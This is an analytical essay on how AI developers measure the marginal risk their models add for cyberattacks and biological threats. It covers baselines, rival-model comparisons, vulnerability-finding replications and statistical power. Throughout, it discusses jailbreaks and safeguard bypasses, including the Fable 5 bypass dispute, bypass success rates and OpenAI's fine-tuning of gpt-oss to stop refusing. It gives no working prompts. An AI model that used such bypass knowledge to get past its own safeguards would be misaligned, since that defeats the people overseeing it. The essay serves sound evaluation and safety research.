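| The best rival | 38% | 2 points | Whether withholding this one model would prevent many attacks |

All three uplifts are correct. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals should use the 35 points, because hospitals will face attackers who use AI, whichever company made it. The developer's safety team would learn more from the 15 points, since it designed its existing safeguards for a model that succeeded 25% of the time. The 2 points matter to someone deciding whether to keep the new model off the market, as long as attackers can get the rival's help.

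Using the figure for one decision to settle another is a mistake. A lead of only 2 points over the rival may be a good reason to release the model, but it is no reason to call the task harmless. The 35-point figure is a good reason to worry about AI-assisted break-ins, but it doesn't follow that withholding this model would prevent them. If a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with more than 10 points of uplift, the new model would need them on either of the first two baselines but not on the third.

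The rival baseline also depends on who releases first. If the new model had come out a week before the rival, and the developer's last model had been the best available until then, the new model would have added 15 points and the rival none, even though both models would be the same.

Attackers can also use both models, so the uplift is the difference between having the rival alone and having both. If using the two together raises the chance of success to 50%, because each is good at steps where the other is weak, the uplift is 12 points rather than 2. Williams and colleagues think two risky models would probably give attackers some extra benefit in combination. A test that runs each model separately will miss that benefit.

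### What developers compare their models with

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts the options into two groups. A pre-AI baseline, such as 2023-level technology, excludes modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented example, the new model's uplift is 35 points against a pre-AI baseline and 2 points against a post-AI one.

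Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' frontier safety policies, which set out what dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The developers did not consistently specify which of the two baselines they used. This matters because switching baselines can make the same model look much safer. Alaga and Chen were especially concerned about a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

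They recommend that developers state whether a baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could meet the first recommendation by naming a single baseline, but publishing the uplift against both baselines would be more useful, since the difference, 33 points in the example, is the uplift that attackers can already get from the rival model.

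Some of the inconsistency comes from loose wording. Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, is based on whether a model helps substantially more than published research or "existing tools, such as internet search". GPT-5.5 is arguably an existing tool, but the example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline. Williams and colleagues conclude only that the phrase might include other models. The new model in the example has an uplift of 2 points if GPT-5.5 counts as an existing tool, and 35 if the baseline is pre-AI. Microsoft's framework is clearer, because it includes currently available open-weight models in the comparison. Meta's sets its highest risk level at threats that would not occur "without this particular model", so it seems that a model would stay below that level if even one rival were equally capable and usable. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies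 this in practice.

Other companies used more than one baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before adding safeguards. When deciding how strong the safeguards had to be, Anthropic could also consider what other developers had released. This is fine in principle because the two steps have different purposes, but a reader who sees only "uplift" in a summary can't tell which step it came from.

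A numerical threshold can still leave the baseline unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found frequent use of words such as "meaningful" and "sufficient" with no clear baseline. One of the more precise thresholds, from Magic, which builds coding models, counts a model as critical if it makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert. As quoted in the paper, the threshold doesn't specify the baseline for that comparison. If a rival's model had already cut the cost eightfold, a model that cut the original cost tenfold would meet the threshold against a no-AI baseline, but would make the attacks only 1.25 times cheaper than the rival's model does.

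Jackson and colleagues also argue that frameworks should compare new models with humans or non-AI tools, but that most compare them with the current state of the art, including other AI models. "Most" is probably too strong, since Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. Some of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues quote include no comparison. For example, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, whether or not another model can do the same. On this evidence, companies more often leave the baseline vague than choose a clearly bad one.

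Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' policies still had no shared baseline, using a mixture of human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open-weight models also still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and proprietary models.

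### Comparing models in the same state

A baseline should specify both the competitor's model and whether its safeguards are working or bypassed, because the same model can give very different help in each case. The basic rule is to compare both models as the public gets them, or both with their safeguards bypassed. An unmatched comparison can also be useful, but for answering a different question.

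Suppose the 40% and 38% in the example are the success rates when someone has bypassed each model's safeguards. When the safeguards work, people succeed 8% of the time with the new model and 20% with the rival. There are then four possible comparisons, and subtracting the rival's rate from the new model's gives:

| | Rival as the public gets it (20%) | Rival bypassed (38%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model with safeguards working (8%) | −12 points | −30 points |
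| New model bypassed (40%) | +20 points | +2 points |

A negative uplift figure means that people would do better with the rival model. It does not mean that the new model prevents attacks, since anyone who notices the difference can keep using the rival model.

The −30 points in the top right corner is mostly due to one model's safeguards being on and the other's being off, though it would look good in a press release. The bottom left comparison is the hardest for a developer to pass. Anthropic made that comparison on 12 June, between Fable 5 after a bypass and other public models that, it said, needed no bypass. The mismatch therefore worked against Anthropic. If a rival matches a bypassed Fable 5 on some task without a bypass, it should also match it with one, unless the bypass makes the rival's answers worse.

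For a release decision, a developer needs both of the matched comparisons, because some users will get past the safeguards and others will fail. As in the earlier sum for Fable 5, it can weight the two states by how often a bypass works. If bypasses work 90% of the time on the new model and 10% of the time on the rival, the overall chances of success are:

New model: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 8% = 36.8%

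Rival: 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 20% = 21.8%

The uplift is 15 points, although the models are only 2 points apart when both are bypassed. If the bypass rates are swapped, the new model's figure falls to 11.2% and the rival's rises to 36.2%, so most attackers would have little reason to use the new model. Two developers with almost equally capable models can therefore face very different release decisions.

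An incident is different because somebody already has a working bypass, and the safeguards' average performance no longer matters for the people who have it. The useful comparison is between the bypassed model and whatever those people can get from the rival. If their technique works only on the new model, they can get only the rival's public version, and the bypass gives them 20 points. If it also works on the rival, the bypass gives them 2 points, and fixing the new model alone would achieve little. The dispute over Fable 5 was about an incident, so Anthropic compared the right states on 12 June, whatever one thinks of the tasks.

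Someone judging the total danger needs the absolute risk, which is the full 40%, measured with every model in the state that attackers can get it into. A pre-AI baseline helps explain that total by showing that 35 of the 40 points come from AI. A rival baseline can't do this, because it subtracts most of the danger.

Open-weight models are difficult to compare with closed ones because, for an attacker who can remove the refusals, an open model's public and bypassed versions are nearly the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes to set precautions according to how an open release compares with the best closed models. Open models at the same level would get standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below it would get simpler evaluation. This could lead to the wrong precautions if the comparison ignores safeguards. Suppose an open-weight model gives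 an attacker a 28% chance of success once its refusals are removed, while a closed rival gives 38% when jailbroken and 20% in the version most people can use. The open-weight model is weaker when both are bypassed, but it is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can't jailbreak the rival.

The framework does acknowledge part of the problem. It counts the added risk of an open model as minimal only if the model's abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

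### Rival baselines or fixed ones

The main argument for using a competitor's model as the baseline is that it isolates the effect of the developer's decision. A developer can withhold its own model but not its competitor's. If attackers would do almost as well without the new model, withholding it deprives honest users of some benefit and prevents few attacks.

Blocking requests can considerably hinder honest users in cybersecurity, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It puts finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find in a lower-risk category, though it still blocks many requests of this kind as a safety margin. Blocking all of them would stop defenders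 from using Fable 5 to find flaws that an attacker could find with another model.

Anthropic doesn't apply this reasoning to everything. It says it also blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. On a plain reading, the fact that eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report would not make it acceptable under this rule. Anthropic called the reported behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work, so it may not think the rule covers a simple demonstration. But a claim about rival models is relevant only to Anthropic's policy on finding flaws, not to its policy on generating exploits.

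The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons against keeping the baseline fixed. A company that holds itself to the standards of 2023 may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to continue without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a fixed baseline ignores. The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because a fixed baseline would constrain them, but the point about competition is hard to dismiss.

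Another common argument is weaker. Williams and colleagues note that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than the total, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. This is a reason to use some baseline, but not to prefer a rival's model to the technology of 2023. The rival's model may well be harder to measure, since the developer has to find out what it can do and how good its safeguards are.

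A fixed baseline has the big advantage of staying the same for everyone. Two companies that both report uplift over the technology of 2023 can compare their figures, and one company can compare its own over several years. A competitor can't lower the standard by releasing something reckless. With a moving baseline, a model's score can change while the model stays the same. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, for instance, help finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, scores well above zero in 2021 and zero today.

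Safety rules in older industries mostly limit the total risk, so a company can't meet such a limit by showing that a competitor's product is just as dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

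European transport regulation has a relative rule, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB differs from a rival-model claim in its reference point. It becomes stricter as the existing state of the art gets safer, whereas a rival-model claim uses the most dangerous model that attackers can get, so the standard becomes looser as models get more capable. A new railway system also often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins those already available. Biosecurity research is a closer parallel. According to Williams and colleagues, people in that field sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk. Those laboratories work under strict regulation, though, which limits how far they can act on this reasoning.

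A fixed baseline is a much weaker limit when only one company uses it. Suppose attackers succeeded 5% of the time in 2023, and a developer promises never to release a model that raises that rate by more than 10 points. The rival's model already raises it by 33 points. The developer has to withhold its new model, but attackers who can use the rival's model have a success rate only 2 points lower than if the new model had been released. If every developer had made and kept the same promise, the reduction would have been at least 25 points, because no available model could give attackers more than a 15% chance. A fixed limit therefore helps most when it binds the whole industry. A company acting alone can still use a fixed baseline to decide when a task has become dangerous enough to need safeguards, and a rival baseline to estimate how much those safeguards will achieve.

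## Giving both models the same task and the same conditions

Even with the right baseline, a comparison can go wrong if the testers treat the two models differently. A fair head-to-head test works roughly like this:

1. Choose the tasks before seeing any results.
2. Give both models the same inputs, tools, time and budget.
3. Put equal effort into getting the best performance out of each.
4. Grade all the answers by one rubric, without telling the graders which model wrote which.
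5. Count false alarms as well as successes.

Several security firms compared public models with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each left out at least one of these steps, and they came to opposite conclusions about the same software flaws.

Mythos Preview is a restricted model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months before Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. The company withheld details of over 99% of them because they were still unpatched. The flaws it described included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old bug in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, a related system.

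### AISLE's test

Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. AISLE isolated the faulty function from the FreeBSD code, told eight models what it did and which value came from the network, and asked them to assess it. Each model answered a single request without tools. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

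The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, and AISLE's prompt contained a hint about the kind of arithmetic error. Even so, only one of the eight models, gpt-oss-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, labelled the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then gave gpt-oss-20b the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE responded by running six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Three models reported a flaw in every run on both versions. They had described the real flaw correctly in the vulnerable code, so they weren't just guessing, but a maintainer could not have used their answers to tell the two versions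 apart.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it runs a system for finding and fixing flaws that can use models from different companies. Fort argues in his article that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". To his credit, he published the full transcripts and the result on patched code. He also warned that the test gives an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search, because they received the relevant code, often with hints.

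Others repeated the result without the warning. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper models. Flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* treated the result as disproving any claim that only a frontier model could do this work.

### How a replication becomes easier than the original

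AISLE gave its models a different task from the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* summarises Anthropic's method. Mythos Preview got a whole codebase in an isolated environment, ranked the files by how promising they looked, and ran the software to check its guesses. Anthropic made many attempts in parallel and used another pass to filter out weak findings. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. AISLE had already picked the file and the function, so its models only had to confirm that something was wrong there.

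Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help matters. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the same simple prompt eight times, once with the whole file and once with only the faulty function. For three leading closed models, the number of runs out of eight in which the main finding was the right flaw, at least in part, was:

| Code supplied | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
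| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD, faulty function only | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, faulty function only | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of its eight runs on the FreeBSD file, but only after reporting a different bug. Even the whole-file test gave the models a lot of help, since someone had to choose that file out of 35,000.

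Fort replies that any well-designed system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before prompting a model for a judgement. This is a good defence of supplying a short extract, but a poor one of the OpenBSD hint. Software could prompt a model to check every function of an operating system for that kind of arithmetic error, but it would also have to prompt for all the other kinds of error, and each check would produce its own false alarms.

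A replication can also be easier because the flaw is already public. According to AISLE, FreeBSD published its advisory on 26 March, almost two weeks before the small models were tested. A model with web access could have looked the flaw up, and one trained later could have memorised it. Neither seems to explain AISLE's results, because its models had no web access and several of them, including both gpt-oss models, dated from 2025. Anyone who repeats the test with newer models will have to account for both possibilities.

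Hindsight can affect the judging, too. No model in Vidoc's test found the flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The closest attempt noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what the check was for. Vidoc knew the answer, so it could see that this was nearly right and scored it as partial. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had a misleading report, probably among many others. One remedy is to have a reviewer who doesn't know the answer choose which reports to pursue before anyone looks for the target flaw among them.

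Finding previously unknown flaws avoids these problems. AISLE says its system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE also found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. These findings are much better evidence of discovery than the extracts were. But they come from AISLE's full commercial system, and Fort says the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so they don't show that a cheap model can replace Mythos Preview.

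Discoveries made with Mythos Preview also need a comparison. Companies that tried it reported finding many bugs, but Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found them too.

### Choosing the tasks

Outsiders could test other models only on the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, all of which Mythos Preview had found. A test made up of one model's successes automatically gives that model a perfect score, so a rival can at most tie. A test made up of AISLE's curl discoveries would favour AISLE in the same way.

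Testers can also bias a comparison by choosing tasks after they have seen the results. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. AISLE tried the scanner on 15 flaws it had previously found in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The scanner reliably detected only a handful, and AISLE put the one it detected most reliably in the results table. Fort discloses this and adds that some of the others were missed by every model. A reader who looks only at the table will see that every model detected the OpenSSL flaw at least once.

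The same article tested six models on a newly discovered FreeBSD bug, and each found it in at least two of three runs. The bug was in the test because gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, had already found it. If a weak model can find a bug, other models are likely to be able to find it too.

A better method would be to run both models on current code, lock away their reports, and score them some months later against any flaws disclosed in the meantime. Nobody could leak the answers or choose tasks to suit one model, because nobody would know the answers when the models ran. The result would come too late for a release decision or a dispute like the one in June, but it would show how far to trust the quicker tests.

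### Inputs, tools and budget

Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's eight whole-file runs, but it found the same flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs. Vidoc used an open-source coding agent and had the model divide each file into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could look elsewhere in the codebase to check a suspicion. Vidoc chose the file but says it didn't choose the chunks by hand.

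Three and eight runs are small samples, but the gap is too wide to dismiss as luck. A comparison between Mythos Preview in Anthropic's setup and Opus 4.6 in Semgrep's would mostly measure the difference between the setups. But better tools didn't help every model. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs with Vidoc's tools.

Vidoc ran both models on five kinds of flaw. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time, as well as one in Botan, another encryption library. Neither got more than a partial result on wolfSSL or the video software FFmpeg. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate academic system that used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a wolfSSL flaw Mythos had reported, in 2.25 hours and for $1.39. If Vidoc tested the same flaw, a cheaper model with better tools fully identified it when two more expensive models could not.

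Giving both models identical tools is not always fair, since a setup built for one may handicap the other. Fort reports that gpt-5.4-nano could spot a kernel flaw more than 20 years old but couldn't reliably produce output in the format the scanner needed, so AISLE wrote extra code to interpret its answers. A tester who insisted on the standard format would have scored the model near zero, although an attacker would have fixed the formatting problem.

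The budget can mean money or the number of attempts, and the two give different results when one model costs far more per attempt. Semgrep notes that a model needing ten tries is still good value at a tenth of the price. For a question about harm, equal money is usually the better match, because attackers can spend their savings on further attempts. But the tester has to count all the costs. AISLE spent under $100 on computing to scan the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and run its other experiments. Fort contrasts the price of the cheap models with the tens of thousands of dollars that Anthropic quoted for its search. The $100 doesn't include reviewing the 30 to 40 most promising findings, which AISLE did partly by hand and partly with stronger AI systems.

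### Equal effort, and OpenAI's comparison with its rivals

An attacker who has the weights of an open model can train it further, so elicitation takes more than running the model with sensible tools. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested what such an attacker might achieve with it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology while giving it access to a web browser. They trained another version on hacking puzzles.

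On biology, they compared the trained model with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, in a version that didn't refuse. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. Against the open-weight rivals:

- On the practical knowledge test, it was about level with Kimi K2.
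- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.
- On long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, no difference from any of the three stood out from the noise.
- On troubleshooting protocols that experts had written down specially for the test, it was clearly ahead.

SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more biology tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

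The rival models did not receive the same adversarial training, and they mostly lacked the same tools. OpenAI bypassed their refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling, and used a commercial research product apparently built on DeepSeek to estimate what browsing would add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rival models' worst-case abilities.

Suppose a new model scores 50 and its rival 48, and training would add 8 points to either. If the developer trains only its own model, it will report a lead of 10 points, but an attacker who trained both would find a lead of 2. OpenAI was arguing that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, so the uneven training made its case harder to prove. A rival that matched or beat the trained gpt-oss without the same training was probably at least as capable.

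In a more even comparison, Wallace and colleagues also tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, which is closest to how they tested the open-weight rivals. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This result supports their conclusion that the release would add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

On hacking, however, OpenAI's only comparison was with o3. It did not test any other company's model, so the results don't show whether a rival's model was as good.

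OpenAI guarded against leaked answers more carefully than most. It blocked websites with solutions to the hacking puzzles and pages that named them, and it kept the professional-level puzzles out of the training set. The experts who wrote the troubleshooting questions chose protocols that no one could find online.

A company that wants its own model to look harmless can do the reverse of what OpenAI did and put more effort into testing the rival's model. Its testers might spend two weeks getting a competitor's model through a task that their own model did in an afternoon, then report that both can do it. That report would be true, but it would omit the difference in time, which matters to an attacker in a hurry.

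### Scoring and false alarms

Semgrep's headline finding was that none of its five models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints. But in its function-only test on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right function and described the nature of the bug in all 24 runs. The headline finding depends on a strict rubric, which gave a full score only if the model also worked out how far the data could overrun its allotted space. AISLE's headline count required only that a model identify the flaw. The 24 runs would probably have counted as successes by that standard, so the two firms disagree about this flaw much less than their headlines suggest.

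Semgrep published its definitions and the result of every run, so readers can check this and spot mistakes. For example, the article's text says that DeepSeek R1 failed all eight function-only runs on FreeBSD, but its table shows the right function in four of them.

Automatic scoring gave DeepSeek R1 full marks on the OpenBSD flaw in one run because its answer contained all the right keywords, even though it concluded that the code was safe. A human grader would catch that error, but one who knows which model wrote each answer may be kinder to the model they expect to do well. None of the firms reports hiding the models' names from its graders. AISLE's letter grades, from A+ to F, leave particular room for judgement.

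False alarms matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose a codebase has v flawed functions and c sound ones. A model detects a flawed function with probability d and raises a false alarm on a sound one with probability f. The share of its alarms that are real is

v × d / (v × d + c × f)

With 1 flawed function among 1,000, a model that detects every flaw but raises false alarms at the rate AISLE saw on patched code, two in three, produces one real alarm among 667. A model that misses half of all flaws but has a false-alarm rate of 1% does about 30 times better on this measure, since nearly 5% of its alarms are real. A test that counts only detections would rank the two models the wrong way round. (Patched code looks almost the same as the vulnerable version, so the rate on ordinary code is probably much lower than two in three.)

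Fort tried to deal with this with a scanner that makes the model review each finding several times before reporting it. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the patched version. But the second figure counts only false reports of this flaw, not any others the scanner may have made on the same file. The article gives no detection figures for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

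In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a researcher who teaches a course on this kind of work, reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. One model's run ended with 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw he was looking for. A different model dropped that flaw during its reviews. Repeated runs on the file containing the flaw usually did recover it, which supports Fort's claim that small models can detect it. Fort had also argued that scanning a whole directory gives the same result as scanning the single file, because the scanner treats each file separately. That holds for detection, but someone scanning the directory still has to pick out the real flaws from a list of mostly false findings.

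The researcher then added a filter that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which cut the 30 findings to 5. When he fed in the FreeBSD flaw separately, the filter kept it in all five attempts. But he designed the filter after reading the false alarms, so a fair test would use code he hadn't seen.

### Tasks that every model passes

All eight models in AISLE's test found the FreeBSD flaw in the short extract, so that task can't rank them. They may be equally good at finding flaws, or one may be far better and the task was too easy to show it. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. The OpenBSD task separated the same models sharply, with grades from A+ to F. The same problem can occur at the bottom of the scale. In OpenAI's tests, every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints, which doesn't mean they were all equally bad at hacking.

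A ceiling matters less if the question is only whether a rival can do this particular task. If everyone can find a given flaw, withholding one model won't keep the flaw hidden. But equal results on an easy task don't show that the models have equal ability in general. To show that, testers need a range of tasks, including some that at least one of the models fails.

In Anthropic's Fable 5 comparison, Haiku 4.5 did as well on the exploit demonstration as the model behind Mythos 5, so the task was too easy to measure the difference between them.

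Hindsight is less of a problem here than in the Mythos dispute. According to The Record, Katie Moussouris wrote that the code Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 contained publicly known vulnerabilities and others the researchers had planted. Fable 5 wasn't searching a vast codebase for unknown flaws. If the other models got the same code and the same requests, they had no advantage over Fable 5, except perhaps that the known flaws were in some of their training data.

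### What else the same jailbreak would open

A jailbreak demonstrated on an easy task may not work on harder ones. In the invented figures below, the jailbroken model and its rival get identical results on the easy task whether or not the jailbreak works on harder tasks. If it doesn't, the harder requests go to a weaker fallback model, as blocked requests to Fable 5 do.

| Task | Rival's success rate | New model, if the bypass is narrow | New model, if the bypass is broad |
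| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (the one demonstrated) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 40% | 35% | 85% |
| Hard | 5% | 2% | 60% |

Testing more competitors' models on the easy task would only add more results for that task. Whether a bypass is harmless or dangerous depends on how the new model responds to harder requests, and experiments on a competitor's model can't show that.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity makes this distinction. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including other AI models. Another is breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for. The tests of rival models are relevant only to the first.

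Anthropic says CAISI's testers agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is more relevant to breadth than any number of rival models, but Anthropic gave no figures. The new classifier doesn't settle the question either because, as Tom's Hardware notes, Fable 5 keeps the underlying ability, so a different technique might still reach it.

Within these limits, the comparison is useful. If Anthropic reported its tests accurately, other companies' models could produce the outputs in Amazon's report. Those outputs alone therefore can't show that the bypass released an exceptional hacking ability, and an official who wanted to argue that the bypass was dangerous needed other evidence. CyberScoop likewise wrote that the capabilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

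Anthropic could have looked for that evidence itself, since it has both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could have tried the reported technique on tasks ranging from easy to very hard, including some that GPT-5.5 fails. If the bypassed Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the hard tasks, the technique would be far more serious than Amazon's examples suggest. If it had dropped to the level of Opus 4.8 as soon as the tasks got difficult, that would have been much stronger evidence that the technique is narrow than eight models passing the same easy test.

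## How much evidence shows that two models are equivalent

A competitor's model "can" do a task if it succeeds once, even if that took 30 attempts. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, but it didn't give the number of attempts. An attacker would want to know how often each model succeeds.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

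Suppose one model succeeds in 90% of its runs and another in 10%. If p is the success rate per run, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Over 30 runs, the stronger model is practically certain to succeed at least once, and the weaker one has a 96% chance. A tester who records only whether each model succeeded at least once will therefore nearly always report that both can do the task. But the stronger model takes about 1.1 runs on average to succeed, while the weaker one takes 10.

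| (Invented costs) | 90% per run | 10% per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success in 30 runs | almost 100% | 96% |
| Average runs per success | 1.1 | 10 |
| Average cost, at $20 a run | $22 | $200 |
| Average machine time, at 2 hours a run | 2.2 hours | 20 hours |
| Average checking time, at 30 minutes a run | 33 minutes | 5 hours |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success | 2 | 29 |

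A criminal who expects to steal a million dollars won't care about the extra $178, and can save time by starting all the runs at once. Checking the results is often the bigger problem. Software can automatically test whether an exploit opens the target machine. But a novice with ten laboratory plans, one of which works, may have no way to tell which one it is without spending weeks on each. If the novice can try only one plan, the chance of success is still 10%, the same as with a single run.

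Failed attempts can also get an attacker caught. Suppose each failure on a live network carries a 20% chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker with enough money for unlimited attempts has a p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p)) chance of succeeding before being locked out. That is 98% with the stronger model and 36% with the weaker one.

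Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the scoring matters. Reflection gave Beam, an open-weight model, and 12 other models three attempts at each of ten DNA-design problems. Beam solved every problem at least once, as did ten of the other models. But Beam succeeded on 82% of its attempts, which ranked it eleventh of the 13, while GLM-5.2 and two other models never failed. (Reflection excluded two Beam attempts that ran out of time. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 77%.) On another biology task, with graded scores, Beam ranked eleventh by average score and fifth by the best of its three attempts.

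Even a perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeds on its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%, since a model with that rate would succeed one time in 20. By the same standard, three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%, and ten out of ten with 74%. It takes 29 successes in a row to rule out rates below 90%. The tasks in Amazon's report seem to have been easy, so GPT-5.5 probably does them reliably, but the statement that it "could" do them is compatible with a much lower success rate.

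### Ten runs each on AISI's network

AISI publicly compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. In the first round, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as "nearly as good" at finding and exploiting bugs, and The Decoder reported that it matched Mythos.

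AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. As it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so Mythos Preview now seemed twice as good.

Twenty runs are too few to support either conclusion. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for 6 successes against 3. If the two models had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in roughly 37% of such comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if that figure is below 5%.

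This result doesn't show that the models are equally good. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would have needed to succeed in 9 of its 10 for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if one model's true success rate were double the other's, at 60% and 30%, a test with ten runs each would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time.

The observed difference is 30 percentage points, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about −12 to +72 points. The formula is rough for samples this small, but a better one would still give a very wide interval. The results are therefore compatible with GPT-5.5 being somewhat better or Mythos Preview being far better. For the first round, the same calculation gives −28 to +48 points, so "nearly as good" was a fair description of the counts, but the counts were weak evidence of how the models compare.

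AISI's test conditions limit what even more runs could show. The networks are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving with a bigger token budget. The Decoder also notes that the first round had no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Both models benefited from this, but the less reliable one might do relatively worse on a defended network, because its extra failures would give defenders more chances to notice it.

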